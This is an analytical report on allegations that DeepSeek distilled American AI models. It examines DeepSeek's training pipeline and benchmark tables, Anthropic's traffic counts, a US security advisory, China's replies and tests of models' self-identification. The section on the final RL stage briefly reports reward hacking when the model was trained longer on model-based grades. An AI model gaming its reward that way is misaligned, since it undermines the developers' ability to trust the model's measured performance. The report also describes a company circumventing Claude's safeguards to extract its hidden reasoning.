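R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began writing "wait" far more often. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and the score jumped.

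DeepSeek's researchers describe this as the model developing its own reasoning strategies. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, is more sceptical in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. He points out that GRPO rewards every token in a successful attempt, including those in dead ends, so the training doesn't specifically reward good steps. He and the researchers disagree about what the long text means, but the rise in the score needs an explanation either way.

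R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Because DeepSeek had trained it only on problems with checkable answers, it was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. On IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, it scored 46.6%, compared with 86.1% for V3.

### The stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability and correct these faults. It combined SFT and RL in four stages, and an outside model could have contributed to each stage.

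| Stage | Training material | Source, according to DeepSeek | What an outside model could have supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start (SFT) | Thousands of readable worked solutions | R1-Zero, with editing by V3 and human annotators | Reasoning traces |
| Reasoning RL | Attempts at checkable problems | The model in training | Problems and test cases |
| Main SFT | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | The model from the reasoning RL stage, V3 and V3's SFT dataset | Answers to general questions |
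| Final RL | Attempts at checkable and general tasks | The model in training, with grades from programs and reward models | Grades |

DeepSeek also tested the model after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column, uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
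| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reasoning RL | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After main SFT | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Traces from o1 would have been most useful in the cold start, since a few hundred good traces can greatly improve a base model. DeepSeek first described this stage in an early version of the R1 paper, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The passage lists several ways of collecting training examples, including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers with reflection and verification", but does not name the models.

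The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version *Nature* published in September 2025, gives a fuller account. R1-Zero solved thousands of problems several times each, and DeepSeek kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more to match, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek doesn't name the model in that sentence, but it does say that V3 polished the reasoning and summaries. It says it wanted the conversational style mainly because users prefer reasoning that reads like a person's thoughts. R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person.

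Even if the cold-start traces had come from o1, R1's scores on mathematics and science would not have depended on them. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME without a cold start, and R1 scored only 1.9 points higher. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 4.3 points lower than R1-Zero. The comparison is weaker evidence about programming, where R1 scored 15.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench. This reasoning also holds only if DeepSeek did train R1-Zero without examples.

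In the reasoning RL stage, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which reduced language mixing but slightly lowered performance. Some of its programming problems had no test cases, so DeepSeek had its older model V2.5 write programs to generate them. It then used known correct and incorrect solutions to select the useful tests. An American model could also have done this work without leaving an obvious trace in R1's writing.

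For the main SFT stage, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model, so the cold-start examples influenced R1 only indirectly. The model from the reasoning RL stage made several attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones as training examples. For some problems that a simple program couldn't check, DeepSeek used V3 to compare the attempts with the known answer. The other examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and questions about the model itself, and many came from V3's SFT dataset.

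Text from ChatGPT could most easily have entered the dataset through these general examples, because OpenAI sold such answers openly and no program can check most of them. The general examples made up 22% of the dataset by count but only about 6% by tokens, or roughly 250 million tokens. They would have affected R1's manner and general helpfulness much more than its mathematics.

The final RL stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used general tasks only in the last 400, because longer training on model-based grades led to reward hacking. It trained the helpfulness grader on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared. This stage produced the largest gain on AlpacaEval, 25.5 points.

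If DeepSeek's published figures are right, V3 was already about as good at judging answers as the American models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so DeepSeek would have gained little by paying for an American model to compare the answers. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3's score on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers, as 87.0%, compared with 86.7% for the best version of GPT-4o and 88.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

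### Distillation within DeepSeek

DeepSeek has never denied using distillation. R1 taught six smaller models, and DeepSeek's larger models have also learned from one another.

V3 learned much of its reasoning from an internal version of R1. That model's solutions were accurate but too long, and it tended to overthink. DeepSeek therefore trained an expert model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, on a mixture of R1's solutions and ordinary ones. It applied RL to combine the strengths of both, then used the experts to generate SFT examples for V3. For writing, role-play and simple questions, V2.5 generated the answers and human annotators checked them.

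To measure the benefit, DeepSeek trained one version of V2.5 on short worked solutions and another on the experts' solutions. The second scored higher on both MATH-500 (83.2% vs. 74.6%) and LiveCodeBench (37.4% vs. 31.1%). Its answers to the mathematics problems were about twice as long.

DeepSeek credits this distillation for V3's strength in mathematics. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, while GPT-4o scored 9.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.0%. DeepSeek's own reasoning model is a more natural explanation for such a large lead than help from GPT-4o. But the scores don't rule out that help, because a student model can surpass its teacher if the developer discards wrong answers.

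DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and used the finished V3 to edit R1's training examples, yet it also used R1 to train V3. This is possible if DeepSeek trained several internal versions of R1 and used an early one to train V3. But DeepSeek doesn't describe how it trained that early version, so its account of where V3's reasoning came from is incomplete.

V3.2 and V4 were also distilled from DeepSeek's own specialist models. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) cites V3.2 as an example of training experts in separate fields and then distilling them into a general model. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained each V4 specialist with SFT and then RL using GRPO. On-policy distillation replaced the mixed RL stage used for V3.2.

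A closed American model is very unlikely to have been the teacher during V4's on-policy distillation, because that method normally needs the teacher's output probabilities. For questions without checkable solutions, V4 graded its own answers against lists of criteria, and RL improved its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek says this needed few human annotations.

An outside teacher could have contributed earlier. Each specialist started with SFT, and DeepSeek added examples of agentic work, one of R1's weak points, between V4's ordinary pretraining and its post-training. DeepSeek describes these steps briefly and does not say who or what produced the examples.

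### DeepSeek's answers to *Nature*'s referees

R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported on 17 September 2025.

In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said it had pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without any synthetic data. But it had noticed that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. It also said it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, when developers often use their best data.

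These statements are narrower than a general denial. DeepSeek's statement to the referees about R1 covered reasoning examples from OpenAI, but not ordinary answers or text from other companies' models. Its statement about V3's base model covered only pretraining. DeepSeek's papers do name sources other than OpenAI for most of the post-training data, mainly V2.5, V3, R1-Zero and human annotators. If those descriptions are complete, OpenAI's text reached V3 and R1 only through the web.

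Two researchers quoted in the same article found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, said he could not be completely certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But he thought it probably didn't need them, based on other labs' attempts to replicate the method.

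### What the base model had already learned

A more serious objection is that R1-Zero may have benefited from OpenAI's models even if DeepSeek trained it as it says. GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces sometimes, so the model must start as what Science News calls a decent guesser. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, it has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the effort is wasted. Science News suggests that V3's base model may have guessed well partly because its web data included outputs from OpenAI's models.

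DeepSeek partly agrees, saying that the mathematics and code in its pretraining data contained a lot of reasoning, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. If RL mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, as Yue and colleagues found for smaller models, the origin of those abilities matters even more. Text generated by OpenAI's models could then have contributed to R1 even if DeepSeek never collected a reasoning trace.

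This text is unlikely to have taught the model to reason at length. DeepSeek puts the knowledge cutoff of V3's base model at July 2024, and OpenAI released o1 that September. Web pages written after the release would also have contained few of o1's reasoning traces, because OpenAI hid them. The OpenAI answers in V3's data would have come from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which rarely revise their work. On a collection of 2024 mathematics contests, GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the problems and wrote an average of 711 tokens on each, while R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 tokens for its reasoning.

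DeepSeek also ran RL for about 10,000 steps on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | |
| Qwen2-Math-7B with Alibaba's own post-training | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B with DeepSeek's RL | 22.3 | 18.1 |

The AIME 2025 result is especially useful because Alibaba released the base model before that contest, so the model could not have memorised the answers. RL evidently improved its mathematics a great deal without any text from o1. But 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and DeepSeek's other attempts at RL on small models had failed. Alibaba had specialised Qwen2-Math-7B in mathematics, which probably made its guesses better.

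This experiment cannot rule out a contribution from GPT-4, whose answers were already on the web when Alibaba trained Qwen2-Math. A cleaner test would use a base model pretrained only on text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Replications by other teams have the same limitation, because their base model, Qwen2.5-32B, had probably also learned from AI-written web pages. The three outside teams in Hu and colleagues' comparison all improved this model's AIME score by RL alone, which is good evidence that the method works without DeepSeek's data or any teacher during RL. Their results don't reproduce R1-Zero's score, because Qwen2.5-32B is much smaller than R1-Zero's base model.

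OpenAI's text on the web therefore probably contributed something, though nobody has measured how much. Other developers who scraped the web in 2024 would have collected much the same pages, so this accidental distillation gave DeepSeek no particular advantage over them.

### How far outsiders can check the account

DeepSeek has published the weights of V3's base model, R1-Zero and R1. Anyone can check the models' reported scores, and a lab with enough chips could run GRPO on the base model and compare the result with R1-Zero. A close match would show that the published method can produce a model like R1-Zero, but not that DeepSeek used only that method, because the weights don't include a list of the training text.

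The training data would be better evidence, but DeepSeek has not released it. In an assessment, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquired data. CRFM gave it credit for describing its synthetic data, but found that it had not fully explained the data it used to get from V3 to R1. The assessment also quotes a DeepSeek policy page that mentions proprietary datasets from third-party providers. Those datasets could contain text from American models even if DeepSeek never requested any itself. *Discover Artificial Intelligence* published a critical commentary on the *Nature* paper. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by the same author, explains that the supplement lists how many problems DeepSeek used, but not exactly where they came from or how DeepSeek collected them.

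Some of DeepSeek's numbers are also hard to reconcile. At 32 problems per step, R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would have used 332,800 problems, counting repeats. DeepSeek says this was 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different problems, but its list of reasoning problems for RL has fewer than 90,000. DeepSeek may have used a larger set for R1-Zero than the one it lists. The discrepancy shows that DeepSeek's account, though detailed, has gaps, but it isn't evidence of distillation.

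The account is also more believable because it includes failed attempts. DeepSeek reports that it tried to guide the model with a search method like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, and separately with rewards for individual reasoning steps, but abandoned both. A company could invent such failures, but they are what one would expect from researchers working out for themselves how to build a reasoning model.

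DeepSeek's answers to the referees covered only R1 and its base model. DeepSeek released V3.2, V4 and V4.1-Flash later, so the denial in *Nature* does not apply to them and does not address OpenAI's memo of February 2026.

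## Reports of DeepSeek's use of US models

American AI companies log the requests sent to their models, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on DeepSeek's account. OpenAI referred to such records in a February 2026 memo but gave no figures. Eleven days later, Anthropic published a count of DeepSeek's requests to Claude. It published a much larger count in September, two days after three US security agencies issued an advisory on Chinese distillation.

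### Anthropic's first count

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, or less than 1% of the total.

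Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so DeepSeek's staff would have had to get around its restrictions to use the model for any purpose. The evidence of distillation is the content of their requests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning on many kinds of task, which could serve as training data, and grade answers against lists of criteria, as a reward model does in RL. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics, which might make a model more acceptable to the Chinese authorities but would not make it more capable.

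Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company with "high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. The DeepSeek accounts sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Tracing accounts to researchers is stronger evidence than tracing them to a reseller, because one reseller can serve many unrelated customers. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

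The number of exchanges is weak evidence of distillation by itself, because ordinary testing could produce as many. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software bugs, has 500 tasks. If a model needs 50 requests per task, one run takes 25,000 exchanges and six runs take 150,000. The grading could also have been part of testing, since developers often use a strong model to judge another model's answers. The requests for written-out reasoning and for alternatives to sensitive questions are harder to explain as testing.

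Anthropic did not connect DeepSeek's exchanges to any particular model. It had better evidence of what MiniMax did with its data, because it detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

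### The advisory of 8 September

The NSA, CISA and FBI made a much broader claim on 8 September 2026, when they called distillation the "critical core" of AI development at six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. They said DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including R1, and to reduce its computing and research costs. They also objected that the $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out the cost of distilled data.

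The agencies listed twelve American models that DeepSeek had allegedly distilled and nine kinds of ability it had sought, including legal work, agentic functions, question answering, coaching, and creative and occupational writing. The list omits mathematics and software engineering, both of which appear in the agencies' list for Moonshot. The omission may not mean much, because the advisory's summary says that DeepSeek targeted "reasoning capabilities". Still, most of the listed abilities are general assistant skills, and training examples of that kind had little to do with R1's mathematics scores.

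The advisory's entry on DeepSeek does not give the number of exchanges or explain how the agencies identified the company. The agencies infer that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication. Scale is good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't show how much of their models' ability came from it. A company could send millions of requests to American models and still get most of its models' ability from its own pretraining and RL.

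The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says political leaders "tacitly encouraged" the practice, which is a stronger claim.

### The advisory's dates

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled the twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. But it later released updated versions, so the table compares each American model with the first version of V3 or R1 that came out after it.

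| American model on the list | Release | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 (December 2024) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1 update (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1 update (May 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
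| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't exactly match any OpenAI model names. The first could mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second probably means GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025. At least nine of the twelve models therefore came out after both V3 and R1.

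The simplest explanation is that the agencies meant the later updates as well. DeepSeek kept using the V3 name throughout 2025, and an agency tracking the company's activity might not have distinguished between versions. Some of the pairs in the table are still too close together in time to be plausible. Claude Sonnet 4 came out six days before the R1 update, which would have left very little time to collect data, train on it and test the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, which is not "mid-2025", so either the list or the stated period must be wrong.

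If the agencies did mean the updates, most of the models they list are irrelevant to the DeepSeek models that caused the alarm in January 2025. Those listed models also don't support the agencies' objection to the $5.6 million figure, which the agencies cite from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini could have contributed to the original V3.

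OpenAI's o1 is not on the list. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to make R1, and Interconnects describes the accusation as a claim that DeepSeek extracted reasoning traces that OpenAI kept hidden. The obvious source would have been o1. The agencies may have evidence about o1 that they chose not to publish, so its absence from the list doesn't clear DeepSeek. But the listed models that predate V3 and R1 could not have supplied long reasoning traces.

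### The traffic of July 2026

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic released a second set of figures in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It said it had found new distillation campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek during 14 days in July, an average of about 860,000 a day.

Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, puts the total for all the campaigns at roughly 190 million exchanges. DeepSeek accounts for about 6% of these, and Alibaba for over 151 million between May and July. Stan describes DeepSeek's campaign as smaller in total but "far denser". It was denser than Moonshot's, which averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day if it ran from May through July. On the same assumption, Alibaba's averaged about 1.6 million a day, nearly twice DeepSeek's rate.

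According to Anthropic, DeepSeek passed some requests from customers who had chosen a DeepSeek model in a coding tool to Claude Opus without telling them. One customer, an employee of a Chinese technology company, was analysing internal documents about a flagship AI programme. Another was working with data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry, and the requests exposed valid passwords for a government database. Anthropic also says DeepSeek got around its protections to extract Claude's hidden reasoning.

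DeepSeek may have passed customers' requests on to Claude because Claude gave better replies than DeepSeek's own model, which would have pleased the customers, and because it could save the exchanges as training data. Anthropic says DeepSeek both gave customers Claude's replies and saved exchanges for training. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 12.1 million exchanges were relayed requests, or how many DeepSeek saved, so the total can't be read as the size of a training dataset.

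Customers' requests would make unusually good training material because people use coding tools for real tasks, with their own files, errors and changes of mind. Claude's replies to a series of such requests record how a strong model works through a long task, which had been one of R1's weak points. If DeepSeek did train on the July exchanges, it probably gained more per token than it would have from ordinary questions and answers.

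Anthropic states that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, another of the seven, used Claude's responses to their users' conversations as training data. It says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 with Claude's output, but it does not name a DeepSeek model trained this way.

Anthropic again attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but the companies sometimes used the same resellers. Some accounts it links to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic assigned some of this shared traffic to the wrong company, DeepSeek's figure could be too high or too low, though the total for all seven companies would still be right.

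The July exchanges cannot explain V4's abilities, because DeepSeek released V4 three months earlier, in April 2026. They could have contributed to later models, perhaps including V4.1-Flash. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February were early enough to have helped with V4, but there were far fewer of them.

### Converting exchanges to tokens

Companies measure training data in tokens, while Anthropic counts exchanges. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated how much text Moonshot and MiniMax had collected. Applying the same rate to DeepSeek gives

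150,000 × 10,000 to 25,000 = 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens

for the exchanges reported in February, and

12,100,000 × 10,000 to 25,000 ≈ 120 to 300 billion tokens

for those in July.

| Text | Examples or exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, reported in February | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Main SFT dataset for R1, also used to distil R1 into smaller models | about 800,000 | about 4 billion |
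| SFT dataset for Olmo 3 | | 20 billion |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude in 14 days of July | 12.1 million | 120 to 300 billion |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges, reported in February (Lambert's estimate) | 16.4 million | 150 to 400 billion |

Lambert wrote in February that DeepSeek's exchanges were "only scratching the surface" as an experiment and would have a negligible effect on V4. He thought DeepSeek might have been testing the use of lists of criteria for grading. He considered it extremely unlikely that Claude had graded attempts during an RL run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. He thought a small team had probably done the work without most of the people training DeepSeek's models knowing.

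His judgement does not apply to July, when the volume was about 80 times as large. He called the text that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected "a substantial amount" that could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and DeepSeek's July exchanges contained nearly as much. He also thought it would be reasonable to make an SFT dataset of 200 billion tokens, ten times the size of Olmo 3's, and that is near the middle of the July range. Even 300 billion tokens is less than 1% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro, so this text could not have replaced pretraining.

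The rate for converting exchanges to tokens is uncertain, and Lambert did not intend it for DeepSeek. If the exchanges averaged 5,355 tokens, as R1's SFT examples did, the February exchanges would contain 0.8 billion tokens and the July ones 65 billion. Taken literally, the agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange, which would give 0.15 billion and 12 billion.

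Coding sessions add another complication because they repeat so much text. A coding tool typically sends the model the whole conversation so far with every new request. If a session has *n* requests and each adds *t* new tokens, the exchanges contain

t + 2t + … + nt = t · n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total, of which only *nt* are different. A session of 20 requests that each add 1,000 tokens would produce 210,000 tokens of traffic, or 10,500 per exchange, but only 20,000 tokens of distinct text. If most of the July exchanges were like this, 120 billion tokens of traffic would contain roughly 12 billion tokens of usable text, and Claude would have written only part of that. This is still more than R1's whole SFT dataset.

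The February volume, though, may have been more useful than its size suggests. Hu and colleagues' student model needed only 920 solutions, and 150,000 exchanges could have supplied more than enough judgements to train a grader like R1's. The better reason to expect a small effect on V4 is that DeepSeek already had its own reasoning models to write traces and grade answers. For the same reason, the much larger July volume would have helped little if it mostly covered tasks DeepSeek's models already did well. Lambert points out that researchers have often seen a student get unexpectedly worse after training on a teacher's outputs.

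### From requests to a better model

Logs like Anthropic's can show that DeepSeek's staff had access to Claude and how often they used it. Requests for Claude's hidden reasoning are also good evidence of intent to distill, since comparing test scores doesn't require that reasoning. But for these exchanges to have improved a DeepSeek model, the company would have had to save the replies, keep them after filtering and use them to train a model that it later released. That model would also have had to be better than one trained on data from DeepSeek's own models or from open-weight ones. Most of this would have happened on DeepSeek's computers, which Anthropic's logs don't cover.

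Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can give "significant uplift" in coding, agentic work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This is indirect evidence of a gain, but Anthropic gives no figures and does not describe the student model. The student model matters because one with little reasoning ability could gain far more from Claude's text than a DeepSeek model that had already been through large-scale RL.

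In February, Anthropic said that the rapid advances of Chinese companies depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Lambert, who had the same figures for all three companies, thought Anthropic's concern was fair but did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the companies' post-training. Neither measured distillation's effect on a released model.

The number of exchanges that Anthropic detected is a lower bound on DeepSeek's use of American models, if the attribution is right. Anthropic's July figure covers two weeks and includes only requests that the company recognised as DeepSeek's. Anthropic cannot see requests to OpenAI's, Google's or xAI's models. A developer can also obtain American models' outputs without sending any requests. Anthropic says SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude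 from data vendors. Such conversations would appear in Anthropic's logs as ordinary use by the original customers.

The 12.1 million detected exchanges are a lower bound on DeepSeek's use of US models, but not on how much of those models' output it trained on. DeepSeek may have used some exchanges only to answer customers and filtered out others as wrong or repetitive. Its training data could therefore contain much less US model output than the detected traffic, or more if it had other sources.

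The companies reporting this traffic compete with DeepSeek, whose low prices put pressure on theirs. Anthropic also supports American restrictions on chip exports to China. It argued in February that undetected distillation makes these restrictions look ineffective, because people take Chinese progress as proof that innovation can get around them. These interests give Anthropic a reason to publicise the campaigns and to describe their effect in strong terms. They are less of a reason to doubt the counts, which come from records a company needs anyway to bill its customers. Anthropic's statements about what DeepSeek gained deserve more caution, because they are inferences about work it could not observe.

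### Replies from China

The Chinese government rejected the agencies' advisory within a day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's AI development came from technological self-reliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry had not addressed any of the allegations about individual companies or disputed the description of how they got access.

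The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer on 9 September, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, including American ones, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Much of the reply is about whether distillation is acceptable, and it does not specifically deny that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models.

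Both ministries were responding to the US government, and they spoke before Anthropic published its September report. The report's claim about customers' data drew a different response. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot for sending sensitive user data to Claude. The regulator had summoned all seven companies that Anthropic named and questioned staff at those two, according to Stan. It had not decided on any penalty by 22 September.

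DeepSeek had not commented publicly on the investigation by then either. Its most detailed denial is still the one it gave *Nature*'s referees in 2025. DeepSeek is under investigation at home and faces possible American sanctions, so it has good reasons to say nothing, and its silence is not an admission.

The Chinese regulator could learn things that Anthropic cannot, because it can question DeepSeek's staff and demand the company's records. But it is investigating where customers' data went, so it could confirm that DeepSeek sent customers' requests to Claude without establishing whether DeepSeek trained a model on the replies.

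## What tests of the released models show

Anyone can put questions to DeepSeek's released models. Some researchers have tested the models for signs of a particular teacher model. Others have measured how far DeepSeek's models trail the best American ones, and some people treat that lag as further evidence of distillation.

### Models that give the wrong name

When asked which model it is, V3 sometimes answers that it is ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that V3 was trained on ChatGPT's answers, because a language model can't look up where it came from. It answers "Who are you?" with likely text, and much of the text written about AI assistants after 2022 was about ChatGPT. Developers usually correct this by training the model on examples that contain its correct name. Without enough of these examples, a model may call itself ChatGPT because it was trained on ChatGPT's answers or on web pages about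 ChatGPT.

American models also misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a survey of 102 models in which 36 named another model at least once. When asked in Chinese, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. A larger survey of 190 models, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, found that about 60% gave a name other than their official one at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. A single screenshot of a model giving the wrong name is therefore very weak evidence of distillation, though a model that keeps giving the same wrong name deserves more attention.

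Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that seven of 27 models misidentified themselves. They also list earlier cases, including Google's Gemini-Pro, which said in Chinese that it was Baidu's model Wenxin. They attributed the errors to hallucination, the tendency of models to produce fluent but false statements, because the confused models' answers differed statistically from those of other models. This difference is good evidence that the models weren't relabelled copies, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a student with its own base model would also keep many of its own habits.

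### Two measures of distillation

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such clues into scores. They presented the paper at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

The first measure, identity consistency evaluation, tests how easily a model can be pushed into giving false information about itself. A program starts with 50 questions about the model's developer, partners and location, half of them translations. It places the questions in misleading contexts such as role-play, keeps the wordings that produce false answers and varies them further. Another AI model compares the answers with the facts, and the score is the share of attempts that produce a contradiction. The loose version counts any contradiction, while the strict version counts only false claims to be another known model. The hard version also requires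 that the prompt contain no identity-related keywords, so that it can't have suggested the name.

| Model | Loose | Strict | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Of the eight models in the main comparison, V3, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus gave a wrong identity most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao hardly ever did. But V3's score falls from 25% to 7% under the hard rule, so the prompts may have suggested many of the false names.

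The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a strict score of 0.29, higher than V3's, while the version with Meta's post-training scored 0.08. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, post-training lowered the score from 0.21 to zero. Lee and colleagues describe this as a higher degree of distillation in base models. A simpler explanation is that the base models learned from web text containing other models' outputs, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge can happen. The score therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly a developer has taught a model its name.

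The test can also miss a model that did learn from another. Microsoft designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT, but Phi-4 usually said that Microsoft had made it, alone or with OpenAI. Scores can also change quickly from one version of a model to the next. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used a newer test with indirect questions and follow-ups, and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 made false claims about itself in 61% of conversations and its successor K2.6 in 11%. The drop may only mean that Moonshot trained K2.6 better on its identity. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 52% in a smaller version of the test. Krishna and Jain call their results correlative and say they are not concrete evidence of distillation.

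Lee and colleagues' second measure, response similarity evaluation, compares two models' answers to the same prompts, which cover general questions, mathematics and real users' conversations. An AI judge rates the answers' similarity in style, logic and content from 1 to 5. The table compares each model with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the last column shows a simple measure of overlap in pairs of neighbouring words.

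| Model | Judged similarity to GPT-4o | Word-pair overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 | 0.213 |
| Doubao | 3.72 | 0.216 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 | 0.164 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 | 0.244 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 | 0.269 |

The judge gave V3 a higher score than Phi-4 for similarity to GPT-4o, but V3 shared fewer word pairs with GPT-4o than the French model Mistral Large did. On the mathematics problems alone, V3's similarity score was 4.13, about the same as Doubao's (4.13) and Claude's (4.11) and lower than Gemini's (4.31). Lee and colleagues regard Doubao, Claude and Gemini as the least distilled models.

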